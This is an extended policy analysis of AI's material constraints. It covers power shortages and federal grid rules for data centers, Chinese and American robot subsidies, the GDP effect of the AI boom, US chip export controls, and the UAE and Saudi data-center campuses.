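Even a data center that pays its full share can raise other people's bills. Marciniak describes a study for Virginia's legislature that found no simple subsidy for data centers under the rates at the time. But the study found that the plants and lines needed for future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to the costs of a typical household served by the utility Dominion Energy.

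A faster study shortens only the second step. Cutting the study from nine months to three would save six months, which is useful but much less than the wait for a transformer.

### What federal regulators decided in 2026

In October 2025 the Energy Department directed FERC, the federal regulator, to consider national rules for connecting large electricity users. FERC asked for comments on several of the department's ideas, including faster studies for users that agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. On June 18, 2026, it ordered each of six regional grid operators to justify its existing rules or propose better ones.

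| Matter | Energy Department's proposal | FERC's June orders |
|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Over 20 megawatts | At least 50 megawatts, connected to high-voltage lines |
| Area | Whole country | Six grid operators' regions |
| Length of study | Possibly 60 days for flexible users | 60 to 90 days |
| Grid upgrades | User pays the full cost | User guarantees a minimum payment |
| Federal authority | Extends to connecting large users | No new authority claimed |

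FERC also told the operators to offer large users temporary service while upgrades are under way. A data center could then open before the grid was ready to supply it at all times, if it could cut its use when necessary. Developers would have to meet stricter conditions as a study progressed and disclose similar requests, which should remove some speculative projects from the queue.

The orders were a compromise with the states, which regulate retail electricity sales. FERC left them to decide how utilities charge customers, so households could still bear the costs of data centers in a state that does nothing. One commissioner warned that FERC would use more of its authority if the states forced it to.

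PJM has had the most difficulty. It expects to host up to 70% of future American data centers and to need 30 GW for new demand by 2030, according to White & Case. When its reserves fell short, it planned an emergency auction to buy more power. FERC approved only part of that plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM delayed the auction.

PJM had also proposed letting data centers connect without bringing new power supplies if PJM could cut them off first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of this plan on October 9. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reported that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. FERC kept two small parts, according to *Strike Two* (2026), an article on the gas-industry site Marcellus Drilling News.

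FERC asked for flexible service in June and rejected one version in October. The two decisions may be consistent, because a transmission service that a customer chooses raises different legal questions from a rule about which retail customers lose power first. But developers in the busiest region still don't know what service they will be able to use. Under PJM's new November 16 proposal, the combined study of power plants and large users would take a year, at least four times as long as FERC wanted for large users alone.

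### Ways around the wait

A company that cannot get power from the grid soon enough can generate its own. Li reports that Amazon has been developing a data center at GW Ranch in Texas, beside a planned private gas plant of 7.65 GW. The plant would have more capacity than all the on-site generation the IEA counted as under construction. Running at full capacity all year, it would produce 67 TWh, more than a third of what all American data centers used in 2024.

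Gas plants are cheap compared with the computers they supply. OpenAI's Stargate plans imply that a data center costs $50 billion per gigawatt. Aschenbrenner thought combined-cycle gas plants would cost about $1 billion per gigawatt. Even if they now cost three times as much, a plant would add only 6% to the cost of the data center. The bigger problem is the five-year wait for a turbine, which a developer can shorten only by accepting smaller or less efficient generators.

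FERC's June orders would make some on-site power plants less attractive. Certain users can subtract the power they generate from their demand when the grid operator calculates their transmission charges. FERC thinks large users should not be able to do this without limit, because they still rely on the grid for stability and backup. A completely off-grid site avoids the charge but needs its own spare generators.

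Batteries can cover short peaks, but they can't replace a power plant during a week of calm, cloudy weather. To replace 1 gigawatt from the grid for two hours, a data center needs 2 gigawatt-hours of storage. If batteries cost $250 per kilowatt-hour to install, that storage would cost $500 million, or 1% of the cost of the campus. Ireland, where data centers use 22% of the electricity, now requires new ones to provide generation or storage equal to their maximum demand on the grid, according to Marciniak.

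The cheapest option may be to use less power at the busiest times. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand the grid could take if this were done. They used hourly records from 2016 to 2024 for 22 areas that account for about 95% of peak demand in the United States. They assumed each area's grid could supply its highest past summer and winter peaks. They then added a constant new demand to every hour and calculated how often that new demand would have to fall to keep the total below those peaks.

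| Share of yearly use the new users give up | New demand the grid could supply | Hours a year with some reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

If new users gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity, the average reduction would last 1.7 hours, and they could keep at least half their power in most of the affected hours. A 1 GW data center would give up about 22 gigawatt-hours a year, the same as shutting down completely for 22 hours.

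These figures are better treated as an upper estimate of usable capacity. The Duke researchers did not model the limits of individual transmission lines, so an area with spare capacity in their estimate may have none at the substation where a company wants to build. A data center must also cut its power use whenever the grid operator needs it to, even when customer demand is high. Lehane said that OpenAI designs its data centers to do this, and he praised Texas for letting users who can cut back connect before all upgrades are complete.

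### How large could the American shortage be?

According to NAM, Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers could be short 44 GW of power over three years, almost as much as the 50 GW Anthropic expected American AI to need by 2028. NAM used the forecast to argue for permitting reform, which Congress has since passed as BAAJA.

Other large numbers are less reliable measures of a shortage. Li reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects grid operators to serve only about 28% of more than 1,000 GW of data-center requests. But 28% is at least 280 GW, more than five times Anthropic's figure, and running that much capacity all year would use more than half of American electricity. Most of the unserved requests will probably be for projects that nobody was going to build at that size.

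Forecasts of electricity demand can also fall quickly. PJM first planned to buy 6.8 GW in its emergency auction. By November it might need as little as 0.63 GW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). That would be a cut of up to 91% within a few months. This is one purchase in one region, so it doesn't show that the whole American shortage will disappear, but it is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts.

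Companies can also afford to pay much more for power than they do now. If a 1 GW data center costs $50 billion and its owner wants to recover that in five years, it must earn $10 billion a year before other expenses. At $50 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $440 million a year. Tripling the price would add nearly $900 million a year, or roughly 8% of the combined yearly cost of the data center and its electricity. Leaving the finished chips idle for a year would lose the owner more money than paying the higher power price for 11 years.

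By the same arithmetic, cheap electricity gives China only a small advantage. NAM reports that some Chinese data centers pay half the American rate. Halving a price of $50 would cut the American data center's yearly cost by about 2%. A Chinese company with less efficient chips would lose some or all of that saving.

High electricity prices are unlikely to stop the largest AI companies, although they could hurt households and factories that compete with those companies for power. The wait for power is harder to overcome with money, and each way around it has its own obstacle, whether a turbine order, a local ban or an unsettled federal rule. A shortage of several gigawatts in particular regions seems likely, but a national shortage of 44 GW would occur only if most of these alternatives failed.

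### What limits each country now

Chips limit China's AI development more than electricity does. China can supply far more electricity than its AI chips use, even if some data centers wait years for a grid connection. In the United States, the difficulty of getting power to the right place on time limits many projects, but the country has still received most of the world's AI computing power. American companies also face shortages of memory and advanced packaging, so more electricity would not immediately let all of them grow faster.

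China's position could change quickly if it got more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that exports of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 draws up to 700 watts. Three million would need about 5 GW, or 46 TWh a year, including Epoch AI's allowance for cooling and other equipment. China could supply that with 0.4% of its electricity. Better domestic chips and memory would have the same effect, though probably later.

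The American power constraint could tighten if chip deliveries keep growing 2.5-fold a year and grid connections do not speed up. More flexible data centers or a fall in demand for AI would delay this. On the breakthrough view, the United States needs to supply enough power to its best laboratories for the next few years, which looks achievable. The growth view gives more reason to worry, because robots and the factories that make them would need electricity on top of what data centers use, and China already generates 2.4 times as much as the United States.

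## Subsidies for robots and factories in China and the United States

The growth view depends on robots as well as power plants and data centers, because AI that does only mental work doesn't relieve the shortage of physical labor, such as the crews needed to build a bridge that AI has designed.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 40 doing mental work and 60 doing physical work, and its output needs both in those proportions. If AI takes over all the mental work for free and the 40 retrain, all 100 people do physical work and output rises by two-thirds. Better AI then adds little. If the economy also gets robots that together do the work of five people, and their number doubles every two years, then after 10 years they do the work of 160 people, and output is 4.3 times its original level and still rising.

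The example understates what AI could do without robots, since AI could also design tools that help each worker do more. It is also too optimistic about robots, because they need steel, copper and magnets, and a new mine can take a decade to open. But it shows why people who expect an industrial explosion care so much about robots.

### From Made in China 2025 to AI Plus

China was subsidizing robots well before the current competition over AI. In May 2015 its government published Made in China 2025, a plan to move the country into 10 advanced industries, including robots and machine tools. An accompanying technical roadmap set targets for Chinese brands to supply half of the industrial robots sold in China by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The first Trump administration cited the plan when it imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. Chinese officials soon stopped using the name but kept most of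 the policies.

Chinese robot makers missed the target of a 70% share of their home market. Their share rose from about 28% to 57% in 2024, according to IntelliNews' *China installs more industrial robots than rest of world combined*. It fell to 55% in 2025 because foreign suppliers' installations grew by 27% and Chinese suppliers' by only 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

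China did much better at getting robots into factories. Companies there installed 354,000 in 2025, about five times as many as in 2015. Subsidies explain only part of that increase, since wages were rising and car and electronics makers had good reason to automate anyway. The subsidies were also expensive. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that China's support for favored industries of all kinds costs about 4% of its economic output a year. They found that this support lowers overall productivity by about 1.2%, because money and workers go to companies that use them poorly.

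In August 2025 the Chinese government issued AI Plus, a policy for spreading AI through research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but the published policy doesn't specify what officials will count as adoption. Its targets are for how many people and organizations use the technology, whereas Made in China 2025 had targets for what Chinese companies would sell.

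The five-year plan for 2026–2030, adopted in March 2026, combines the two approaches. According to China Daily (2026), it prioritizes robotics as a "strategic emerging industry" and lists *embodied AI*, meaning AI that controls a robot or other machine, among the industries of the future. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes the aim as turning AI research toward physical uses, with robots as a main source of economic growth, which is very close to the growth view.

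*Humanoid robots* have a roughly human shape so that they can work in places built for people. According to the International Federation of Robotics, the plan forecasts that companies will commercialize them toward the end of the five years. The federation does not expect factories or homes to adopt them on a large scale in the near or medium term, but it expects conventional robots with AI to spread widely within five to 10 years.

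### How China pays for robots

Chinese governments support robot makers with investment, free premises and purchases. The national venture fund in the table opened in December 2025, and the other figures come from a May 2025 Reuters investigation.

| Instrument | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| National venture fund | Investment in robotics, AI and other advanced technologies | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) of central government money, meant to attract 1 trillion yuan in total |
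| City fund | Shenzhen's fund for AI and robotics | 10 billion yuan |
| Procurement | State purchases of humanoids and related technology | 214 million yuan in 2024, up from 4.7 million in 2023 |
| Training center | AgiBot's site in Shanghai, which the city provides rent-free | About 100 robots and 200 human operators |

The trillion-yuan figure is a target for all the money the fund will attract over 20 years, much of it from other investors, and robots are only one of the technologies it covers. Reuters reported that the state had allocated more than $20 billion to humanoids over the previous year, nearly 700 times what it spent buying them in 2024.

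The training centers supply data that robot developers lack. Developers of language models could start with text from the internet, but there is no comparable record of how a hand should move to fold a shirt. At AgiBot's site, people repeatedly guide robots through such tasks for up to 17 hours a day, and the company trains its AI on the recordings. In August 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, promised a larger system for collecting data from real robots to relieve the industry's "data hunger", according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026).

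The Chinese government is also creating demand for robots. In June 2026 the industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned companies launched a campaign to put humanoids and similar machines into regular use by the end of the year, with a goal of more than 100 valuable applications (Gasgoo, *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development*, 2026). *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) reported that local governments and state-owned companies must test and deploy the robots in 2026, in work ranging from manufacturing to disaster relief.

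### How many humanoids, and what they do

Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots, but sources disagree on how many. The counts below for the first half of 2026 come from TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), the research firm Counterpoint Research (2026), and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

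| Who counted | Humanoids shipped | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| IDC | Over 19,000 | China, at 77.9% of the world total |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | World |
| A Chinese application alliance | Over 30,000 | Chinese companies |
| A Chinese industry committee | Over 40,000 | China, at 97% of the world total |

The two highest counts come from Chinese industry groups, which have an interest in reporting large numbers. The counts may also differ in whether they include robots with a human-like upper body on wheels, which some companies sell. The lower counts still show very fast growth. Counterpoint Research found that shipments nearly quadrupled in a year.

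Most of these robots don't do the kind of work that the growth view depends on. Over 60% went to entertainment, research or the production of training data, and another 19% to jobs such as guiding visitors and serving in shops. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Based on Counterpoint Research's total, that is about 4,000 robots in six months. At the 2025 rate, Chinese factories install about 177,000 conventional industrial robots in six months.

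TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a more favorable figure of over 70% in industrial and commercial use. The two figures could be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out for performances, which are a large part of AgiBot's business. In *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), industry executives said the robots still struggle when a task departs from a programmed routine.

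The companies are growing but still small. AgiBot, the largest, had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its rival Unitree had revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in nine months and a profit of 387 million.

### Warnings about a rush

Chinese officials have repeatedly warned that too many companies are making humanoid robots. In November 2025, the NDRC said more than 150 companies were making remarkably similar robots and could crowd out real research, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026, its spokeswoman, Li Chao, again told companies to avoid "blind expansion", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality*.

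Chinese financial regulators went further in September and slowed a wave of initial public offerings by robot companies. The main trigger was the volatile start of trading in Unitree's shares, according to AsiaOne's *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026). Regulators were also examining whether revenue from state-backed projects reflected real commercial demand.

That question is hard to answer when another part of the government is requiring state-owned companies to try the robots. A power company that buys 50 humanoids to satisfy a ministry adds to a robot maker's sales even if the machines save no labor. The purchases may still be worthwhile, because robots improve with practice in real workplaces. But the test of the campaign will be whether state-owned companies order more robots once they no longer have to.

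Local officials have an incentive to keep subsidizing weak companies because each province wants its own robot industry, with the jobs and tax revenue it brings. China's solar and electric-car industries grew this way, becoming the world's largest after years in which too many factories competed and many companies lost money. If growth is the priority, this might be acceptable in exchange for cheap robots, but cities could have spent the money on something else.

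### What the United States has done

The United States has spent heavily on factories but very little on robots specifically. The forecasts for the tax write-offs come from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation.

| Measure | Status | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate write-off for equipment, including robots | Permanent law since July 2025 | About $363 billion over 10 years |
| Immediate write-off for factory buildings | Law since July 2025, for construction that starts by the end of 2028 | About $140 billion over 10 years |
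| Grants for chip factories | Law since 2022 | $39 billion set aside |
| Tax credit for chip factories | Law since 2022, raised from 25% to 35% in 2025 | Depends on what companies build |
| Tariffs | Presidential actions under existing laws | None, since importers pay the government |
| Government shareholdings | Deals under existing laws | $8.9 billion for Intel, $400 million for MP Materials |
| Robot measures in the AI Action Plan | Policy | No new money |
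| National robotics strategy | Proposal | None |

A write-off lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment from its taxable profit at once. The usual rules spread the cost of a factory building over 39 years. On a $100 million building, a profitable company saves $21 million in tax either way, but saving it all in the first year is worth about $13 million more at 7% interest. For a robot, the gain is only about 3% of the price, because the usual rules let companies deduct equipment within several years.

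A company can claim the equipment write-off wherever the robot was made, so the write-off helps factories that use robots more than it helps American companies that make them. Even a 10% tariff on imported robots would cost the buyer much more than the write-off saves. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which is the legal step before tariffs on those grounds.

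Trump's other tariffs have changed often. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down those he had imposed under an emergency-powers law, and the administration turned to other laws. *AI-related inputs drove U.S. businesses' import growth in 2025* (Monroe, 2026) found that the tariffs had not yet changed where American businesses buy their inputs. The administration put lower data-center costs ahead of protecting American factories. A decision Trump made in mid-2025 exempted almost all servers and other goods for data centers, according to the Cato Institute.

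The chip law has helped companies build several large factories, including TSMC's in Arizona. In August 2025 the administration also began taking shares in companies it supported. It bought 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money Intel was already due to receive, mostly from grants under the chip law. Intel therefore gave up shares without getting much new money for construction.

The government's stake in MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earths in the United States, is more relevant to robots. The motors in a robot's joints use strong magnets made from these metals, and China makes most of the world's supply. In April 2025 China began requiring licenses to export some of them, and Elon Musk said the rules were affecting production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid. In July the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of MP's stock and guaranteed a minimum price for its output for 10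 years.

The AI Action Plan calls for the United States and its allies to be "world-class manufacturers" of robots, drones and self-driving cars, but its specific proposals are modest. Agencies would use existing research programs to support new manufacturing technology, and the Commerce Department would bring together companies and officials to identify problems in the supply chains for robots and drones.

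In December 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was meeting chief executives of robot companies, and the administration was considering an executive order on robotics for 2026, according to OODA Loop's *After AI push, Trump administration is now looking to robots*. The companies wanted tax incentives or federal money to help businesses adopt robots, and action against Chinese subsidies, according to iTiger's *After AI Push, Trump Administration Is Now Looking to Robots*. *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy*, from SCSP, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, recommends national goals for adoption and a simpler licensing system for trusted robots.

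### Who has more robots?

The International Federation of Robotics' latest figures show that China is ahead of the United States in total conventional industrial robots. The figures come from its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* and *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025).

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 |
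| Share of world installations | 59% | About 6% |
| Growth in installations over 2024 | 20% | 12% |
| Robots in use, 2024 | About 2 million | 393,700 |

China also has far more factory workers than the United States. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China has 166 robots per 10,000 factory workers, and the United States ranks higher on this measure. China has about 2 million robots, so that ratio implies about 120 million factory workers. The United States has nearly 13 million factory workers, which works out to roughly 300 robots per 10,000. Both countries installed about 30 new robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2025.

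The United States therefore has fewer robots mainly because it has fewer factories, not because its factories are especially slow to automate. On the growth view, the gap still matters, because a country with 10 times as many factory workers has 10 times as many jobs in which to improve its robots. But the shortage of factories suggests that subsidies for robots alone would not close the gap, because American companies would also need more factories to use them in.

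The United States is weaker in humanoid robots. China's AgiBot shipped more than 5,100 in 2025, while the American companies Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped 150 to 500, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), which cited the consultancy Omdia. Fortune (2026) reports a similar pattern, also using Omdia's data.

American humanoids also depend on Chinese parts. In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that building Tesla's Optimus without Chinese suppliers would nearly triple the cost of its parts, from about $46,000 to about $131,000. SCSP warns that the United States could become as dependent on China for robots as it already is for commercial drones.

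### Furman's estimate of the data-center boom

Companies now spend about $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment inside them, or about 2.5% of GDP. This is far more than the factory subsidies, which seem to have done little for American robots. The private spending might have revived manufacturing, but Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the AI boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%.

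Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which this spending had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of it went on imports, including almost 90% of the spending on computers and about 10% of the spending on construction. Imports came to about 1% of GDP, which left roughly 0.3% for American producers.

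Imports don't add to GDP because GDP measures what a country produces. If a company buys a $10 million rack of servers made in Taiwan, statisticians count $10 million of investment and subtract $10 million of imports. The work of the electricians who install the rack does add to GDP, but their wages are a small part of the total cost.

The boom also raised share prices, and people spend more when they feel richer. Including that effect, Furman estimates that the boom raised GDP by about 0.6% in total and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If investment and share prices both returned to their earlier paths, the economy would slow but not enter a recession, with growth about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the next.

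The import share is an assumption based on trade data, and Furman thinks the true share could be higher, which would make the gain smaller. His estimate also leaves out any productivity gains from the new computers. This matters for the growth view because imported chips work just as well as American ones for designing drugs or controlling robots.

The AI boom has not yet revived factory construction in the United States. Spending on building factories, adjusted for costs, fell 22% in a year, while spending on power facilities, including oil and gas, rose 6%. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Higher interest rates probably explain part of this, and some chip factories started with federal grants are now complete. The write-off for factory buildings may still increase construction before it ends.

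### Ding's argument for wide adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments often subsidize the wrong thing. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries become economically dominant by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, throughout their economies. The more common theory is that dominance comes from leading a new major industry and collecting its profits.

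Ding tests the two theories against three industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, and had many of the best scientists. But the United States overtook the other powers because thousands of ordinary factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected its economy to surpass theirs. It never did, which Ding attributes largely to the faster spread of computers through American business.

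In his account, the difference was *skill infrastructure*, meaning the schools, training programs and shared technical standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers. The United States trained many practical mechanical engineers in the 19th century and many programmers in the 20th. Britain's lead in the first industrial revolution similarly depended more on mechanics who could install and repair machines than on famous inventors.

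*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, finds that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, although adoption is growing quickly, and that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. China has a similar problem, according to Ding, who argued in 2023 that it has a "diffusion deficit" because it ranks much higher on international measures of innovation than on measures of how widely its businesses adopt new technology.

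China's robot installations are some evidence against that judgment, at least in manufacturing. AI Plus, which sets adoption targets, is also closer to Ding's advice than Made in China 2025 was. The large sums going to more than 150 humanoid robot makers are much further from that advice, since they create suppliers faster than they create businesses that know how to use the robots.

The past may be a poor guide here. Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and each time people had to learn the new technology. If AI can train a factory's staff, write the robots' software and diagnose their faults, a shortage of engineers would slow adoption much less. Ding's theory also concerns growth over decades of fairly normal trade. A country that adopts foreign robots everywhere could prosper under this theory but still be in trouble if its supplier stops selling magnets.

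Ding's theory nevertheless favors spending on the use of robots over their production. A government that followed it would worry less about where robots came from. It would pay for community-college courses in robot maintenance, set common standards so that machines from different makers worked together, and send advisers to small factories that had never bought a robot. It would then count how many of those factories were using one well. A government that wants to dominate robotics instead gives money to robot makers, protects them from imports and counts the machines they ship.

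The United States already helps small manufacturers adopt new equipment and methods through the centers of its Manufacturing Extension Partnership. The program receives about $175 million a year from the federal government, roughly a fiftieth of what the government paid for its shares in Intel. Trump proposed ending that funding in his 2026 budget request.

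## Chip sales and data centers abroad

Davidson thinks a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it kept its technology from spreading. Neither the United States nor China does this consistently. The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China but has approved some, and it supports enormous data centers in the Persian Gulf for American companies. China has proposed controls on its own AI technology but would exempt anything already public.

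### What a foreign data center is worth

On the growth view, an American data center in Abu Dhabi adds to the capacity of the US-led bloc. It runs on electricity that the American grid doesn't have to supply, and it earns money from customers across Asia and Africa. But its capacity counts toward the bloc only as long as the bloc holds together, and the host country gains from it too. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), points out that a host government can tax the operators, make them work with local partners and encourage them to share knowledge. Working with local partners and sharing knowledge are both forms of diffusion.

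The main worry on the breakthrough view is that someone will steal a model's weights. A data center needs a copy of the weights to run the model, so a spy could steal them even from a site that does no training. A company can reduce the risk by running only older models abroad. Aschenbrenner also feared that a host government would seize the machines, which would be valuable even if every model had been erased.

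### American chip controls since 2022

*Export controls* ban sales of listed goods and technologies abroad or require a license for them. The Biden administration began requiring licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the purpose as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use to build frontier models, whether for civilian or military use.

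The Trump administration has changed its chip export policy several times. The table also draws on ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden requires licenses for advanced chips, then tightens the rules in 2023 and 2024 |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule creates worldwide licensing for chips and controls on some model weights |
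| April 2025 | Trump halts AI chip sales to China |
| May 2025 | Trump's Commerce Department says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Trump lets Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to meet the American limits |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 to approved customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts reviewing H200 licenses case by case |
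| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries |

The administration gave commercial reasons for allowing chip sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in July 2025 that selling weaker American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Trump said the H200 decision would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. A government might give these reasons if it expected a long commercial contest, but they would make little sense if it thought China was a few hundred thousand chips away from a decisive model.

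The approved sales were fairly small. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper line, which includes the H200, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If they were all H200s at $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 chips, which would need about 140 megawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment. A year of sales at that rate would supply about a tenth of the three million chips in the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, and its new chair said national security was changing the company's market.

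### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent thousands of them from a data center in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule in November to align the limits on this remote access with those on physical shipments.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, if it knows the site will provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion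 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. The rule counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them.

Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or stop serving them. Companies had delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may respond by training models in China and renting computers abroad only to run the finished models.

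The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials saw a risk that buyers would pass the chips on to China. Qualifying American companies are exempt but must report their shipments.

At the same time, BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Officials had not enforced those controls since May 2025, so the repeal changed little in practice. But someone who expected one model to decide the contest would probably have kept limits on where companies could send its weights, and might have cared about them more than the chip rules.

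Enforcement of export controls depends partly on Nvidia, which has an interest in selling as many chips as it can. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) reports that the company will require the smaller cloud firms that rent out its chips to use a tool that verifies their users' identities and locations. Nvidia announced this on November 30, three days before senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled into China.

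### The Gulf campuses

During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for a 5 GW data-center campus covering 10 square miles. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest outside the United States and notes that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building the campus and will operate it with American companies.

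The security terms mostly concern who may use the chips. The two governments reserved the computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, which must check their customers' identities. The UAE promised strict measures to keep the technology from reaching anyone else. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. These two commitments, made in return for chips, are close to what a bloc would ask of a new member.

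Saudi Arabia has a similar project. Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW of data-center capacity and is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

Both companies need American licenses for advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. A data center in Texas with 100,000 chips of the previous version has a capacity of just over 200 megawatts, so each authorization covered enough chips for about 70 megawatts, a little over 1% of either company's planned capacity. Licensing in small amounts gives the US government repeated chances to check whether its partners are keeping their promises.

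Very little of this capacity exists yet. Construction of Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, began in 2025 at a cost of $30 billion. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected in late October.

In March 2026, Iran damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain while retaliating for American and Israeli airstrikes. In April, its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. Sources told Reuters that officials now want to spread the rest of the campus across the country, put some of it underground and add defenses against drones and missiles. G42 said work was going as planned.

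Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that a superpower might attack a data center to stop its rival from building superintelligence, but Iran attacked ordinary cloud sites in a war that was not about AI. Both risks make the Gulf a worse place to keep computing that a country cannot do without. Spreading computing across more sites would limit the damage from one missile, but every additional site also needs guards, power lines and protection against spies.

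Electricity may also limit the Gulf's plans. At full size, the UAE's project could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Together, the Emirati and Saudi projects would use about 96 TWh a year at full power, equal to 12% of the electricity the six Gulf states generated in 2023.

### A compute coalition of allies

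Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the United States should work with the Gulf states but rely mainly on democracies. They propose a loose coalition whose members would make it easier to build data centers in one another's countries. To find out what attracts developers, they modeled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt data center in 10 countries and estimated that it would be worth about $10 billion in the United States.

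| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Doubling the price of electricity | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Most of the cost of delay comes from interest. The model discounts future income by 6% a year, so $10 billion received a year from now is worth about $9.43 billion today, a loss of $570 million. This assumes that the owner can put off buying the chips. An owner who already had the chips but no power to run them would lose much more, since a working site of this size could bring in nearly $200 million a month.

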